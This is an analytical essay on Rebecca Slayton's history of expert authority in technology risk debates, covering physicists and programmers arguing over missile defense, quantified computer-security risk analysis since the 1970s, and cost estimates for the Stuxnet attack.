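# Rebecca Slayton on expertise, quantification and whose arguments count in technology risk

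## What Slayton asks and what the thesis says

Rebecca Slayton is a historian of science and technology at Cornell University who studies how experts gain or lose authority when they argue about the risks of new technology. Most of her cases come from American national security since the Second World War. Her first book, *Arguments that Count* (2013), is about how physicists and computer scientists debated missile defense over six decades. A later book project, *Shadowing Cybersecurity*, is about the people who protect computer systems from attack. In both she asks what makes a technical argument persuasive to those who must act on it. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, where researchers warn governments of unprecedented catastrophes.

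Slayton's answer is roughly that experts win influence by making risks calculable, though her claims are more careful than this summary and changed between the two projects.

### From a laser laboratory to the history of expertise

Slayton trained as a physical chemist in a laboratory that studied matter with extremely short pulses of laser light. In 2023 she talked about those years with the technology journalist John Markoff on "The Shadow of Cybersecurity Expertise", an episode of the podcast *Human Centered*. Friends who visited the laboratory wanted to see the death ray, but she spent most of her days getting unreliable equipment to work, and thought lasers made terrible weapons. The gap between lasers and their public image drew her to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the US missile defense research program that followed a 1983 speech by President Reagan. Laser weapons were the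 glamorous part of SDI, popularly known as Star Wars, but the program had other parts too.

Slayton proposed a postdoctoral project that would retrain her in science and technology studies. Scholars in this field use the methods of history and the social sciences to study how scientists and engineers produce knowledge, how others come to trust it, and how technology and politics shape each other. She expected to write about the physicists in the SDI debate, but then noticed that computer scientists were also arguing against the program and that they reasoned quite differently. The physicists talked about laws of nature, while the computer scientists talked about how technology fails. In her book, she tried to explain why the computer scientists' arguments had carried so much less weight than the physicists'.

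Slayton changed her methods when she changed fields. She told Markoff that her doctoral adviser had a hammer and went looking for nails, and that she wanted to ask questions the hammer did not fit. She came to the social sciences "very heavily oriented towards quantification" but also "very skeptical of quantification", and over the years she moved toward historical narrative, though she never gave up numbers altogether. For an article on cyber conflict, she estimated what one famous attack had cost each side. She told Markoff that the figures were "very, very fuzzy" and that she hoped nobody would take them too seriously.

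Slayton works from public debates, interviews, and government papers that were declassified, released or leaked. Corporations are harder to study, she said, because no law obliges them to show how they reached a decision. Her evidence is therefore richest on what experts told the US government. Philip Webber (2014) reviewed the book for the magazine Physics World in *The problem of missile defence*. He regrets that she used only American sources, since British computer professionals made the same case about software in the 1980s, and he objects that she leaves out funding and lobbying. The second objection seems more serious, because if money decides which experts officials listen to, the way those experts argue will explain less than Slayton thinks.

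### Three terms

A disciplinary repertoire, as Slayton uses the term, is the codified knowledge, mathematical rules and habits with which a profession frames a problem and separates its technical part from its political part. For example, a physicist can calculate from the Earth's curvature how long a laser would have a rising missile in view, call the result technical, and leave politicians to decide whether the country should want a missile shield. Webber stresses that drawing this line is itself persuasion, because outsiders defer to experts on the part that experts label objective.

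A repertoire also affects what experts pay attention to. Software was one of the largest risks in SDI, but Richard Garwin, an IBM scientist who opposed the program, saw no point in examining it. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *Arguments That Count* repeats a remark that Slayton took from him: he expected the system to fail for physical reasons, "so why should I waste my time on software?"

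A risk is calculable if experts can work out its probability and size by a method other experts accept. If a company expects a certain computer failure once every four years, at a cost of $200,000 each time, its expected loss is $50,000 a year. Computer security specialists call this figure the annual loss expectancy. Boise State's *Module 1*, a chapter of a 2024 textbook by Charlene Deaver-Vazquez, gives the formula as the yearly rate of occurrence multiplied by the loss from a single incident. If the company has kept good records, a second analyst can check both inputs and should arrive at about the same answer.

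An uncertainty, by contrast, has no accepted probability. Suppose the company fears a foreign intelligence service instead of a worn-out disk. Past attacks do not yield a stable frequency, because attackers choose their targets and change their methods when the defenses change. Slayton's biography at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) refers to the "irreducible uncertainties that characterize intelligent adversaries". An analyst can still write down "10 percent" and do the multiplication, but has no procedure that would bring a colleague with a different hunch to the same number. A formula alone does not provide one. Deaver-Vazquez recounts that two RAND Corporation researchers, Rein Turn and Norman Shapiro, developed formulas for computer security risk that were of little use because nobody had the data to put into them.

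Slayton takes the term "arbitrary complexity" from the software engineer Fred Brooks. It means complexity that software takes on from the human institutions and systems it must fit, and that no natural law governs. In *No Silver Bullet* (1987), Brooks contrasted physicists, who can trust that unifying principles exist, with programmers, whose difficulties come "without rhyme or reason" from interfaces that different people happened to design differently. Slayton gives an example in *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists. In 2007, six F-22 fighters were flying from Hawaii toward Japan when their computers crashed at the International Date Line. The pilots lost navigation, fuel readings and much of their communications, and followed their refueling tankers home. Aerodynamics could not have revealed the fault, because the date line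 is a human convention.

Brooks also wrote that scientists had made progress for three centuries by building simplified models of complicated things, deriving properties from the models and checking them by experiment. This worked because the details they left out were not essential. In software the details are essential, so a model that omits them also omits the places where the program will fail. The physicists' most productive habit was therefore of little help with the computing half of missile defense, which matters a good deal for Slayton's argument. Slayton adds in the article that engineers can make large software reliable only by putting it to real use and correcting the errors that appear, and that even a slight change in operating conditions may expose new ones.

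### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The shorthand about calculable risks runs together three different claims:

- Whoever produces numbers wins the argument.
- An argument counts when a profession has codified rules that make its conclusions look objective.
- Experts can gain authority without proof, by making dangers visible.

Slayton defends the claim about codified rules in her work on missile defense, and she comes close to making the claim about visible dangers in her work on cybersecurity. The claim about numbers is a simplification, and her own evidence counts against it.

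Slayton makes the case for codified rules most plainly in *Disciplining Technopolitics*, her essay on the SDI debate. She argues that experts created certainty about the program's future through "disciplined projections", meaning predictions that follow from the generally accepted mathematical rules of a discipline. The certainty came mostly from that acceptance. Physicists had agreed on their rules long before anyone proposed SDI, so an opponent who disliked the result had to find an error in the application or dispute the physics. Computer professionals had no such rules to protect their arguments. In *Speaking as scientists*, which compares the two professions' replies to Reagan, Slayton finds that physicists reached a measure of consensus around natural laws while computer professionals remained split between theory and practice. Anyone could answer a programmer's warning, as she put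 it to Markoff, by telling the programmer to roll up his sleeves and be a better engineer.

The early history of missile defense supports the same conclusion. According to the publisher's summary of *Arguments that Count*, scientists in the 1950s already knew that stopping intercontinental missiles would take high-speed computers. The government's leading science advisers had no way to analyze the risks of those computers, so they left software out of their analysis and used physics to assess radar and missile performance. Advisers could speak with authority about a catastrophic software failure only decades later, after computing had established itself as a science. According to *Who Speaks for Science?*, R&D World's report of a talk by Slayton, officials in the late 1960s could easily dismiss computer experts' objections as pessimism, but those experts had more standing by the 1980s.

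Even in the missile defense case, some arguments won attention without relying on codified rules. Slayton writes in *Disciplining Technopolitics* that computer experts made their arguments persuasive by appealing to common sense. She told Markoff that few people can follow the physics of a laser beam, but everyone understands Murphy's Law. Webber dates the Reagan administration's first real attention to the software problem to 1985, when a senior software engineer resigned from the program. A resignation is a dramatic public act, and it can persuade people with no mathematical training. The thesis therefore holds up better as an account of why physicists had the advantage than as a rule about what every successful argument must contain.

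Producing numbers was not enough to settle computer security in the 1970s, when US regulators pressed organizations to measure their risks. Slayton studied that episode in *Measuring Risk* (2015). Regulators valued risk measurement because they associated it with objectivity, control and efficiency, but practitioners disputed the final figures and did not accept the method behind them. Slayton concludes that the exercise was most valuable as a way for an organization to learn about itself, whether or not the measurement was accurate, but that many organizations were tempted to complete it without learning from it. By contrast, the computer scientists who invoked Murphy's Law persuaded people without using a number.

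In cybersecurity, nobody can prove that a system is secure, a problem that the missile defense book does not fully prepare readers for. Slayton told Markoff that the experts will promise only that a determined enough attacker will get in. They still find clients, often by breaking things, and she compared them to a doctor who offers to prove his skill by breaking the patient's arm. In *Shadowing Cybersecurity* she argues that such experts gain credibility by exposing some threats while admitting that others stay hidden, the practice that "shadowing" in the title refers to.

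Unlike a physicist's calculation, a successful break-in persuades clients without requiring them to trust a discipline's rules, because they can see that the intruder is inside the system. But it shows only that one hole exists, not how many remain or how likely anyone is to use them. Computer security has not since acquired a rulebook like the physicists'. *The Paradoxical Authority of the Certified Ethical Hacker* examines attempts to certify and market hackers' skills, and in the interview Slayton described certification as a huge business that has not turned security work into a profession in the sociologists' usual sense. This evidence suggests that experts can have authority without an accepted calculation and, to some extent, without a unified profession. The common-sense appeals of the 1980s already pointed in that direction, so Slayton's later work looks more like a change of emphasis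 than a reversal.

### Porter's argument and what the comparison adds

Theodore Porter, a historian at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked why numbers carry weight in public life before Slayton did. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), he argued that the ethic of systematic calculation "responds to a political culture marked by distrust of elites" and even of experts. Officials whose judgment people distrust turn to explicit rules, because a decision that follows a rule looks less like favoritism. On this account, quantification spreads through government mostly because administrators need to defend their decisions, and only secondarily because they follow the example of physics. Jerome Ravetz's *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), a review of the book, retells two of its cases. Victorian accountants and actuaries, whose professional judgment still commanded respect, successfully resisted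 standardized accounting methods for insurance firms. In the United States, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation fought over water projects with rival cost-benefit analyses, which led to ever more elaborate rules of calculation. Ravetz also notes Porter's finding that leading high-energy physicists, who know and trust one another, rely far less on such formal objectivity among themselves.

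Porter explains why officials want numbers, while Slayton asks which experts can supply something officials will accept. She compares two professions, physicists and computer scientists, on a single problem. Both faced the same program, the same administration and the same public. General distrust of experts affected both groups, so it cannot explain why one was heard more easily than the other, and the difference must come from the professions themselves.

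The comparison also shows that a repertoire affects which risks experts see, even before they try to persuade anyone. Stephen Cimbala (2014), reviewing the book for the scholarly forum H-Diplo, points to a passage on missile defense after the Cold War. As a physical system, a defense had better prospects than before because it faced fewer missiles, but as an information system it faced "a wider range of threats, emerging from a larger number of regions". How risky the project looks to an adviser depends largely on which description the adviser starts from. That description does not determine which side the adviser takes, and Cimbala notes that both professions were divided over whether missile defense was desirable or feasible.

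Comparing two professions on one problem is a much better test than studying one profession alone, but it does not isolate the effect of codified rules. Physicists also had prestige, because they emerged from the Second World War with the credit, or the blame, for the atomic bomb. They formed the core of the President's Science Advisory Committee at a time when, as Slayton told Markoff, computing was not central. By the time computer experts gained a better hearing in the 1980s, their field had both a firmer scientific basis and a higher social standing, and the two had developed together.

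## Missile defense, 1949–2012: physicists' limits and programmers' warnings

*Arguments that Count*, which won the Computer History Museum Prize in 2015, follows the physics and computing professions from the first air defense computers to the interceptors of the early 2010s. Physicists already had prestige before missile defense existed, while computing developed alongside it.

### From air defense to Safeguard

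In the 1950s the US Air Force built SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a network of computers that combined radar signals into a picture of approaching bombers. Slayton told Human Centered that air defense produced the first real-time computing and the first major networked computing. It also gave programmers early experience of how large programming projects go wrong. By Slayton's account, each system was more complex than the last, and programmers had no time to finish testing one version before they started on the next.

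Little of this experience shaped the advice presidents received. When the Army proposed Nike-Zeus, an interceptor for ballistic missiles, a panel of presidential science advisers under Jerome Wiesner found it "well designed from a data processing point of view". According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book, computing then dropped out of discussions of missile defense design for more than a decade. Physicists, meanwhile, were vocal about missile defense. Webber cites Herbert York, who told Congress in 1963 that offensive missiles would always have the advantage over defensive ones.

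The dispute became public in 1969, over the Sentinel system and its successor, Safeguard. A long-range interceptor, Spartan, would attack warheads in space, and a faster one, Sprint, would attack those that reached the atmosphere. The physicists' best-known objection, which applied even if every component worked, was about decoys. In space a light balloon travels along the same path as a heavy warhead, and radar can readily tell them apart only after air resistance slows the balloon, which is too late for Spartan. Time's *The ABM* reported that Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, made this argument before a Senate subcommittee while calling the system's components "well designed".

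Programmers had a different worry, about the computer system. In July 1969 the magazine *Computers and Automation* published *The Computer Aspects of a System for Anti-Ballistic Missiles*, which included a letter from one of them, McCracken. He thought the system would be too complex to do its job, because it would face unknowable enemy maneuvers and nobody could test it under operating conditions. He compared it to an airline reservation system that runs for five years on made-up data and must then serve its first 20 real customers, who arrive without warning, in seven seconds and without failure.

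McCracken was still looking for colleagues to sign a statement and for someone with the background to write a technical paper. He opened by calling the deployment a pointless escalation of the arms race, so his technical complaint was easy to read as politics. Computer professionals had not agreed that their profession should speak out. In the same issue, in a separate debate about social questions, one with twelve years' experience objected to colleagues who used a professional group to lend prestige to their personal views.

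Wiesner, by then a critic, also called Sentinel "untestable", and Time quoted him as President Kennedy's former science adviser. Much the same argument reached a national audience from a famous adviser while a programmer was collecting signatures for it in a trade magazine. That suggests a speaker's standing mattered a good deal, although press coverage is only a rough measure of influence. Wiesner also said of the available calculations that, without vital data on the attacking missiles or the defense, "we just pick some numbers that seem rational" and use them to make whatever point is convenient.

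Eminent scientists influenced some votes. Senator Edmund Muskie explained in the Congressional Record that "an impressive array of scientific skepticism" had helped to persuade him. But officials could also misuse their advice. In *Advice and Dissent*, a study of scientists who advised the government, Sidney Drell, who had served on a committee that reviewed Safeguard, complains that the Pentagon's research director credited the committee with recommendations it never made. Scientists also contradicted one another so plainly that the operations researchers' professional society reprinted a Senate report on the testimony in its 1971 guidelines, as *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* records. Congress funded Safeguard anyway, and the Army declared its first site operational in September 1975.

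### Software becomes a subject for experts

Over the next fifteen years, partly because of missile defense, programmers tried to turn their craft into an engineering discipline. Ronald Miller, a retired US missile intelligence analyst, reviewed the book for the American Physical Society (APS). He considers one of its main themes to be how the search for provably reliable defense software pushed government, industry and universities to develop software engineering.

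In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), the computer scientist David Parnas described a test of the programming methods that academics recommended. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to rebuild a working real-time program using those methods, so that they could compare the two versions. They expected the job to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. Parnas concluded that the methods reduced errors but did not eliminate them, and that they worked best for people who had already built something similar.

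Computer experts had gained standing by the 1980s. According to *Who Speaks for Science?*, an advance notice of a talk by Slayton, they had mathematical models for analyzing complex systems they had not worked on themselves, and the Defense Department was putting them on more of its panels. When President Reagan proposed in 1983 to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", the Pentagon no longer ignored programming. Cimbala quotes Slayton's finding that software was "the dominant computing challenge" from the department's very first studies of the Strategic Defense Initiative. Software experts now had more trouble getting officials to accept their conclusion than to notice the subject.

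### Two kinds of argument about SDI

Physicists who argued against SDI typically granted that all the equipment would work, then asked what the laws of physics would still rule out. SDI's own advisers reasoned this way when they described the physical problem. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) assumed that a weapon in orbit could reach targets about 2,000 kilometers away. A circle of that radius covers some 12.6 million square kilometers, or about 2.5 percent of the Earth's surface. If the weapons are spread evenly around the globe and the enemy launches all its missiles from one place, only 2.5 percent of the weapons are in range during the few minutes when the rockets are burning. With 400 platforms in orbit, ten could fire. Adding platforms raises the number in range but not the share. A longer-range weapon or a higher orbit would change the share, but physicists can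 calculate those effects too.

Computer scientists started from the opposite assumption, that the equipment would not work at first. Engineers can test a bridge or an amplifier at a few points and infer how it behaves in between, because a small change in the load causes a small change in the response. Parnas explained that software offers no such assurance, because a program has an enormous number of separate states and a small change in its input can send it down a path that nobody has tried. Programmers therefore work by trial and error, releasing a program when the rate of new errors falls to a level that managers accept and continuing to repair it in use. He recalled programmers who traveled to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

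Parnas (1988), in *SDI*, recalled that the organization running the program invited him in May 1985 to join its panel on battle management computing. He resigned on 28 June and attached eight short essays. The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985) reported that the nine panelists earned $1,000 a day. Parnas was an unusual critic because he had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years and did not object to weapons research. He objected to this system because programmers would have to write its software without knowing how enemy warheads and decoys would behave, part of its network might be destroyed when it was needed, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions beforehand.

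Parnas also examined the proposed remedies, including mathematical proofs of correctness. The proofs he had seen in 1985 covered programs of well under 500 lines. Even a perfect proof would show only that the program matched its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification of what the Soviet Union would do. His central conclusion was that the software might conceivably work, but the country would never have good reason to believe that it would.

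### The Eastport reply

The Eastport Study Group, the panel Parnas had left, finished its report in December 1985. It concluded that industry could develop the necessary computers and software within several years. But its members agreed with Parnas that software of this size would inevitably contain errors, that no full-scale test was possible short of a war, and that neither program proofs nor artificial intelligence would be sufficient by itself. They also criticized SDI's contractors for designing the weapons first and treating the software that would coordinate them as an easy addition, accounting for less than 5 percent of the cost.

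The panel recommended changing what the software had to do by using many small "battle groups" of sensors and weapons that could fight on their own, instead of one tightly coordinated system. Groups that did not coordinate would sometimes fire at the same missile twice, but the panel estimated from preliminary simulations that this would require only about 20 percent more shots during the launch phase. In return, engineers could test one group at a time and infer how the whole system would perform. The panel compared this with the way the military judges its nuclear missiles. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners expect roughly the same proportion in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's.

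This addressed the claim that the system was too complex to build, and it soon entered the political debate. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* faulted critics for assuming that a single unified program would run everything. But inferring the whole system's reliability from that of its parts requires the parts to fail independently, and Parnas had already denied that they would.

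An invented example, not Slayton's, shows how much a layered defense depends on its layers failing independently. Suppose an enemy launches 1,000 warheads at a defense with three layers, each of which stops 90 percent of what reaches it. If the layers fail independently, 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 warhead gets through on average. If there is also a 5 percent chance that a fault in shared software disables all three layers at once, the average rises to 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1, or about 51. Adding a fourth layer, equally good and exposed to the same fault, would only lower the average to about 50. Cutting the chance of a shared fault to 1 percent would lower it to about 11, even with three layers.

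The result therefore depends almost entirely on the chance of a shared fault. Engineers can estimate how well each layer performs by firing at test targets, but they have no comparable way to estimate the chance that all the layers share a mistaken assumption about enemy decoys, because only a war would test that assumption against real ones.

The Eastport panel's partial remedy was to buy different groups from different vendors so that they would not share the same errors. This would help with coding mistakes, but less with mistakes in the common communication rules or in the intelligence about Soviet weapons that every vendor would use. The panel also kept some coordination for the middle of the missiles' flight, and conceded that this part would be hard to test directly and would have to rely on simulation.

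### "Better engineering" and common sense

Critics of Parnas could accept everything he reported about past software and still reject his conclusion. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who helped found artificial intelligence research, wrote in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. In a letter that July, he accused the scientists who said otherwise of speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against SDI. Parnas could answer only from experience, whereas a physicist facing the same accusation could cite a physical law. Past failures could also be explained by earlier programmers having been careless or short of money.

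Mark Halpern, a programmer with almost fifty years' experience, argued in The New Atlantis that software is full of bugs because customers will not pay for anything better. His copy of Microsoft Word cost about $200, and he guessed that a thoroughly debugged version would cost closer to $2,000. He thought a government defending itself against nuclear attack would pay the difference. He even found support in a 1999 interview in which Parnas said that the biggest gains would come from using old ideas properly.

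Halpern has a point about ordinary bugs, but he defines dependability as reacting consistently to given inputs. A missile defense must also react correctly to inputs its designers never saw. Halpern adds that software becomes dependable once people have some real-world experience with it, but the programmers said a nuclear defense would lack that experience.

In *Disciplining Technopolitics*, Slayton connects the faith in better engineering, and the different reception of physicists and programmers, to the technological enthusiasm of American political culture. People who have watched engineers overcome one obstacle after another tend to hear "this has never worked" as a challenge.

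The same lack of formal rules made the programmers' case easy to follow. Parnas avoided jargon so that non-programmers could read his essays, and anyone who had lost a reservation to a computer failure could understand McCracken's airline example. In *Who Speaks for Science?* Slayton asked how anyone could expect a system more complex than any in use to work correctly the first time. "And yet, people argued about it," she added. An appeal to everyday experience can be answered in kind, as Halpern did by citing the Moon landings and the space shuttle.

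### "Proven" defenses in use

By the time Slayton's book appeared, the United States had deployed several defenses against smaller attacks. Officials called some of them proven, a word Slayton disputed in her 2014 essay for the Federation of American Scientists. By then, the Navy's SM-3 interceptor had hit its target in 19 of 23 tests, the ground-based system that protects the United States in 8 of 16, and the Army's THAAD system in 11 of 11.

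Even the perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system that hits only 80 percent of the time would still score 11 out of 11 about once in twelve such series. More tests would solve that problem, but they would not address Slayton's concern that tests differ from combat. Testers controlled the targets closely, and between 2002 and 2008 they aborted more than 11 percent of tests because the target did not perform as planned. They also told crews when to expect an attack, to within a few hours.

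Her main evidence is the Patriot, which hit all six of its targets in tests before the 1991 Gulf War. In the war it missed at least 28 of 29 Iraqi Scud missiles, according to video analysis that Slayton cites, though technical debate about its performance continued. A major reason for the misses was that the Scuds broke up as they reentered the atmosphere and corkscrewed instead of following a predictable path.

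One of the failures was purely a software fault. The Patriot's designers expected it to run for a few hours at a time, but crews in Israel and Saudi Arabia left it on for days. Its control software accumulated a small timing error, which had never shown up while operators restarted the computer every few hours. An interceptor system has to predict where a missile will be a moment later, and a Scud travels more than a kilometer in a second, so a small timing error causes a large position error. On 25 February 1991, one day before the software fix arrived, this error caused a Patriot battery to miss a Scud, which struck an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans.

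An improved Patriot did much better against missiles in 2003, when the Army credited it with stopping all nine that threatened the areas it defended. In the same war, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force blamed, among other things, software that identified friendly aircraft poorly and training that taught operators to trust it.

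These cases also help with Miller's main doubt about the book. In his APS review, he accepts that nobody could realistically test or gradually repair a nuclear missile defense in the past, but he is not sure this is generally true today, given the variety of defenses the United States now has. He seems to be right about defenses against short-range missiles with conventional warheads. Armies use them repeatedly and can survive some misses, and Slayton allows that the improved Patriot was proven against a particular set of targets. But a defense against a large nuclear attack still has the problem Parnas described, that it can't be realistically tested or gradually repaired. Slayton notes that shooting down 10 percent of attackers was enough to deter bombers in the Second World War, whereas a single nuclear warhead that gets through can destroy a city.

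### Calculation, prestige and money

Prestige explains who got a hearing better than calculability does. Physicists were advising presidents before anyone had a method for judging software, and they judged Nike-Zeus's data processing acceptable without one. Parnas got a wide hearing without any accepted calculation. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* called his the first known resignation by a scientist whom the SDI office had hired. By September 1985 his letter and essays were in the files of Jack Matlock, a member of Reagan's National Security Council staff, according to a folder list in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985*. In December, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reported his testimony to a congressional committee. Parnas had a security clearance, a long record of military work and a panel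 seat to resign from, none of which McCracken mentioned having in 1969.

Calculability better explains what happened once the argument began. Nobody on either side needed to dispute the 2.5 percent figure. But a rival panel of computer scientists, the Eastport group, shared most of the premises behind Parnas's warning and reached the opposite conclusion, and neither side had a calculation that could settle the matter. The SDI office endorsed the Eastport report and treated software as a hard design problem instead of a reason to stop.

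Money complicates both explanations. Parnas wrote that every member of the panel stood to profit if the program continued, and thousands of scientists joined a nationwide boycott of SDI research funds, which is the subject of Slayton's article *Discursive Choices*. Webber's complaint that the book neglects funding and lobbying may be overstated, since Miller thinks it thoroughly reports the views of people who stood to profit from contracts. Money explains why SDI survived its critics better than it explains why physicists were more persuasive than programmers, because both professions had members who wanted the contracts.

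Webber's other complaint, that Slayton used only American sources, matters for this question because the British computer professionals he mentions were addressing a different government with different advisers. If they also had trouble being believed, the weakness probably lay in the argument itself. If they were believed more readily, the standing of American physicists would look more important. Slayton's American evidence cannot separate these explanations, because computing gained its models and its status at the same time.

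## Computer security since the 1970s: authority without proof

The programmers who criticized SDI had no accepted way to calculate the risk of a software failure. Federal officials had been demanding such calculations since the 1970s for the more ordinary task of protecting government computers. Slayton has studied how little the resulting figures settled, and how security experts won trust even though they cannot prove that anything is secure.

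### A price for every threat

Boise State's textbook traces the demand for quantified risk to a 1967 Defense Science Board panel, which found it "difficult to make a quantitative measurement of the security risk-level" of a computer system and thought this complicated policy decisions. In 1972 a working group at a government-sponsored workshop proposed a new "data security engineering discipline". Its approach to risk analysis drew on the work of a member, the IBM engineer Robert Courtney. An analyst would estimate the probability and cost of six events: the destruction, disclosure or modification of data, each by accident or on purpose. After the Privacy Act of 1974, risk analysis became the basis of federal efforts to secure data centers, and in 1978 the Office of Management and Budget required agencies to perform it.

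The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) gave agencies a version of Courtney's method. The method multiplies the cost of each threat by its yearly frequency to get the annual loss expectancy (ALE).

Suppose a failure costs an agency $300,000 and happens once in three years, so the ALE is $100,000. If the analyst has the frequency wrong by a factor of ten, the true figure could be as low as $10,000 (one failure in thirty years) or as high as $1 million (a little over three a year). A safeguard that prevents the failure for $50,000 a year is worth buying if the ALE is $100,000, and even more so if it is $1 million, but it is a waste of money if the ALE is $10,000.

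The method allowed errors nearly this large. The National Bureau of Standards told agencies to round costs to powers of ten and to pick frequencies from a scale with roughly tenfold steps, from once in 300 years to 100 times a day. It considered estimates within an order of magnitude accurate enough in most cases, and agencies could refine particular items when they chose safeguards. Such rough estimates are adequate for setting priorities. If one threat has an ALE of $3,000 and another of $3 million, a tenfold error in either will not change which to deal with first. The estimates are much less useful for deciding whether a particular safeguard is worth its price.

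The Bureau also explained how to estimate the frequency of something that had never happened. In its example, between a hundred and a thousand people know that they could change the address on a government check without anyone noticing. Common sense suggests that someone will try it more often than once in thirty years and less often than every ten days, which leaves once in three years or once in a hundred days. The analyst should pick the lower frequency if one or two hundred people know about the weakness, and the higher one if nearly a thousand know or if managers tolerate some dishonesty, so the analyst's opinion of the managers can change the estimate tenfold.

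The Bureau acknowledged that the technique "relies heavily on the intuition, experience and technical knowledge" of the team, and it declined to impose one method on all agencies because risk analysis was still evolving.

In *Measuring Risk*, Slayton values the process of risk analysis above the final figure. A worked example in the Bureau's guideline, about an imaginary agency in Kansas, shows why. A survey of the agency would find that programmers changed the operating system without a formal review, that some night supervisors had little idea what the computer operators did, and that nobody had planned for a long breakdown. Managers could act on these findings without knowing any ALE. The Bureau listed greater awareness of security as a "secondary benefit" of risk analysis, whereas Slayton considers learning the main benefit.

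This also explains her doubts about automation. Boise State's textbook paraphrases her as saying that automated methods appeal to organizations that want to avoid learning about their own vulnerabilities, and that a simple order-of-magnitude analysis is a workable alternative. A program that calculates an ALE from a questionnaire spares staff the tedious work of following each file through the system, but that work is also how they would discover the unreviewed changes. The difficulty with Slayton's position is that regulators can easily check whether an agency has filed a figure but can hardly check whether anyone there learned anything, so organizations that did the analysis only as a formality were responding reasonably to what regulators could see.

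### What Stuxnet cost

Slayton later made a risk calculation of her own. Many policymakers and scholars held that cyberspace favors attackers, but she noticed that they meant different things. Some meant that attacking costs less than defending. Others meant that attackers get more for each unit of effort, or that whoever moves first has an advantage. She recalled on Human Centered that computer scientists made a different claim, that an attacker who tries hard enough will get in, which can be true even if getting in is very expensive.

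In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Slayton defined the balance by comparing the value of an attack to the attacker, minus its cost, with the value of the defense to the defender, minus its cost. On this definition, only a particular operation between particular adversaries has an offense-defense balance, not cyberspace as a whole. That balance depends heavily on how well each side manages complicated technology.

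Slayton summarized the reasoning in a February 2017 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*. Both sides search for flaws, the attacker to exploit them and the defender to repair them. The larger and more complex the system, the less likely the defender is to find every flaw first. But defenders have full access to their own systems, and a well-run organization can continually scan for flaws and install repairs. Attackers who want to damage machinery also need to know how it works. Engineers often pass on this knowledge in person without writing it down, so an attacker may need human spies to get it.

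Her test case was Stuxnet, a worm that came to light in 2010. The United States and Israel designed the worm, which sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. In *Author’s Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton put the attackers' costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran's defensive costs in the tens of millions. Offense therefore probably cost more than defense, the opposite of what most people assumed. The attack delayed the Iranian program by less than three months, according to the policy brief.

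The costs may not have mattered much to either side, because the perceived benefits were so much larger. Slayton estimated that each side valued the fate of Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, based on losses both had willingly accepted, such as revenue forgone because of sanctions. The article puts the perceived benefits two orders of magnitude above the costs, while on the podcast she said one.

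An earlier calculation for the same attack had instead found that the defense cost more. In *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Malone (2012) estimated the cost of the attack at $4.7 million and the defense at $34.3 million, or $7.30 of defense for every dollar of offense. For the attack, Malone added up four years of average federal salaries for ten people, their computers and one $20,000 centrifuge for testing, then increased the total by 25 percent for secrecy. For the defense, Malone averaged three rough guesses at Iran's nuclear budget and assumed that Iran spent the same share of it on security as the American nuclear weapons agency did.

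Malone and Slayton both put the cost of the defense in the tens of millions, so they disagree almost entirely about the cost of the attack. Malone counted the cost of the programmers but left out most of the intelligence work, which Slayton considered the main expense. Her approach seems better, since the programmers could not have sabotaged the centrifuges without detailed knowledge of how Natanz ran them. Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* (2024) also supports her approach, reporting that journalists at the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant put the cost of developing the worm at $1 billion. But the lowest and highest estimates for this well-studied attack now differ by a factor of more than 200.

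Slayton would probably not be surprised. She told Markoff that she had started the estimate "almost as a joke", to show how hard it is to put a standard price on skilled labor. She hoped nobody would take the numbers too seriously, and in her 2017 reply she had already called them order-of-magnitude estimates, made "in large part to demonstrate these uncertainties".

Slayton was replying to Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*. Valeriano thought Stuxnet was probably an outlier and expected better data to come from public breaches and wargames. Slayton answered that many victims keep breaches secret and that intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of the cost of an intrusion. She had also asked an organizer of the National Security Agency's cyber defense exercise how many attempts a successful intrusion takes. The organizer said that they did not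 collect such data because recording each attempt would distract the participants, and that the exercises were too artificial to be a good source anyway.

Valeriano is right that one unusual case cannot establish what cyberattacks generally cost. But Slayton only needed to refute the claim that offense is always cheaper, and a single expensive attack is enough to do that. Her deeper objection to Valeriano's databases is that the complexity of computer systems is arbitrary in Brooks's sense, so the cost of breaking into one system is a poor guide to the cost of breaking into the next. This objection is hard to dispute for a one-time operation against a nuclear plant, but it may be too pessimistic for common crimes such as ransomware, where attackers use the same methods on thousands of similar victims.

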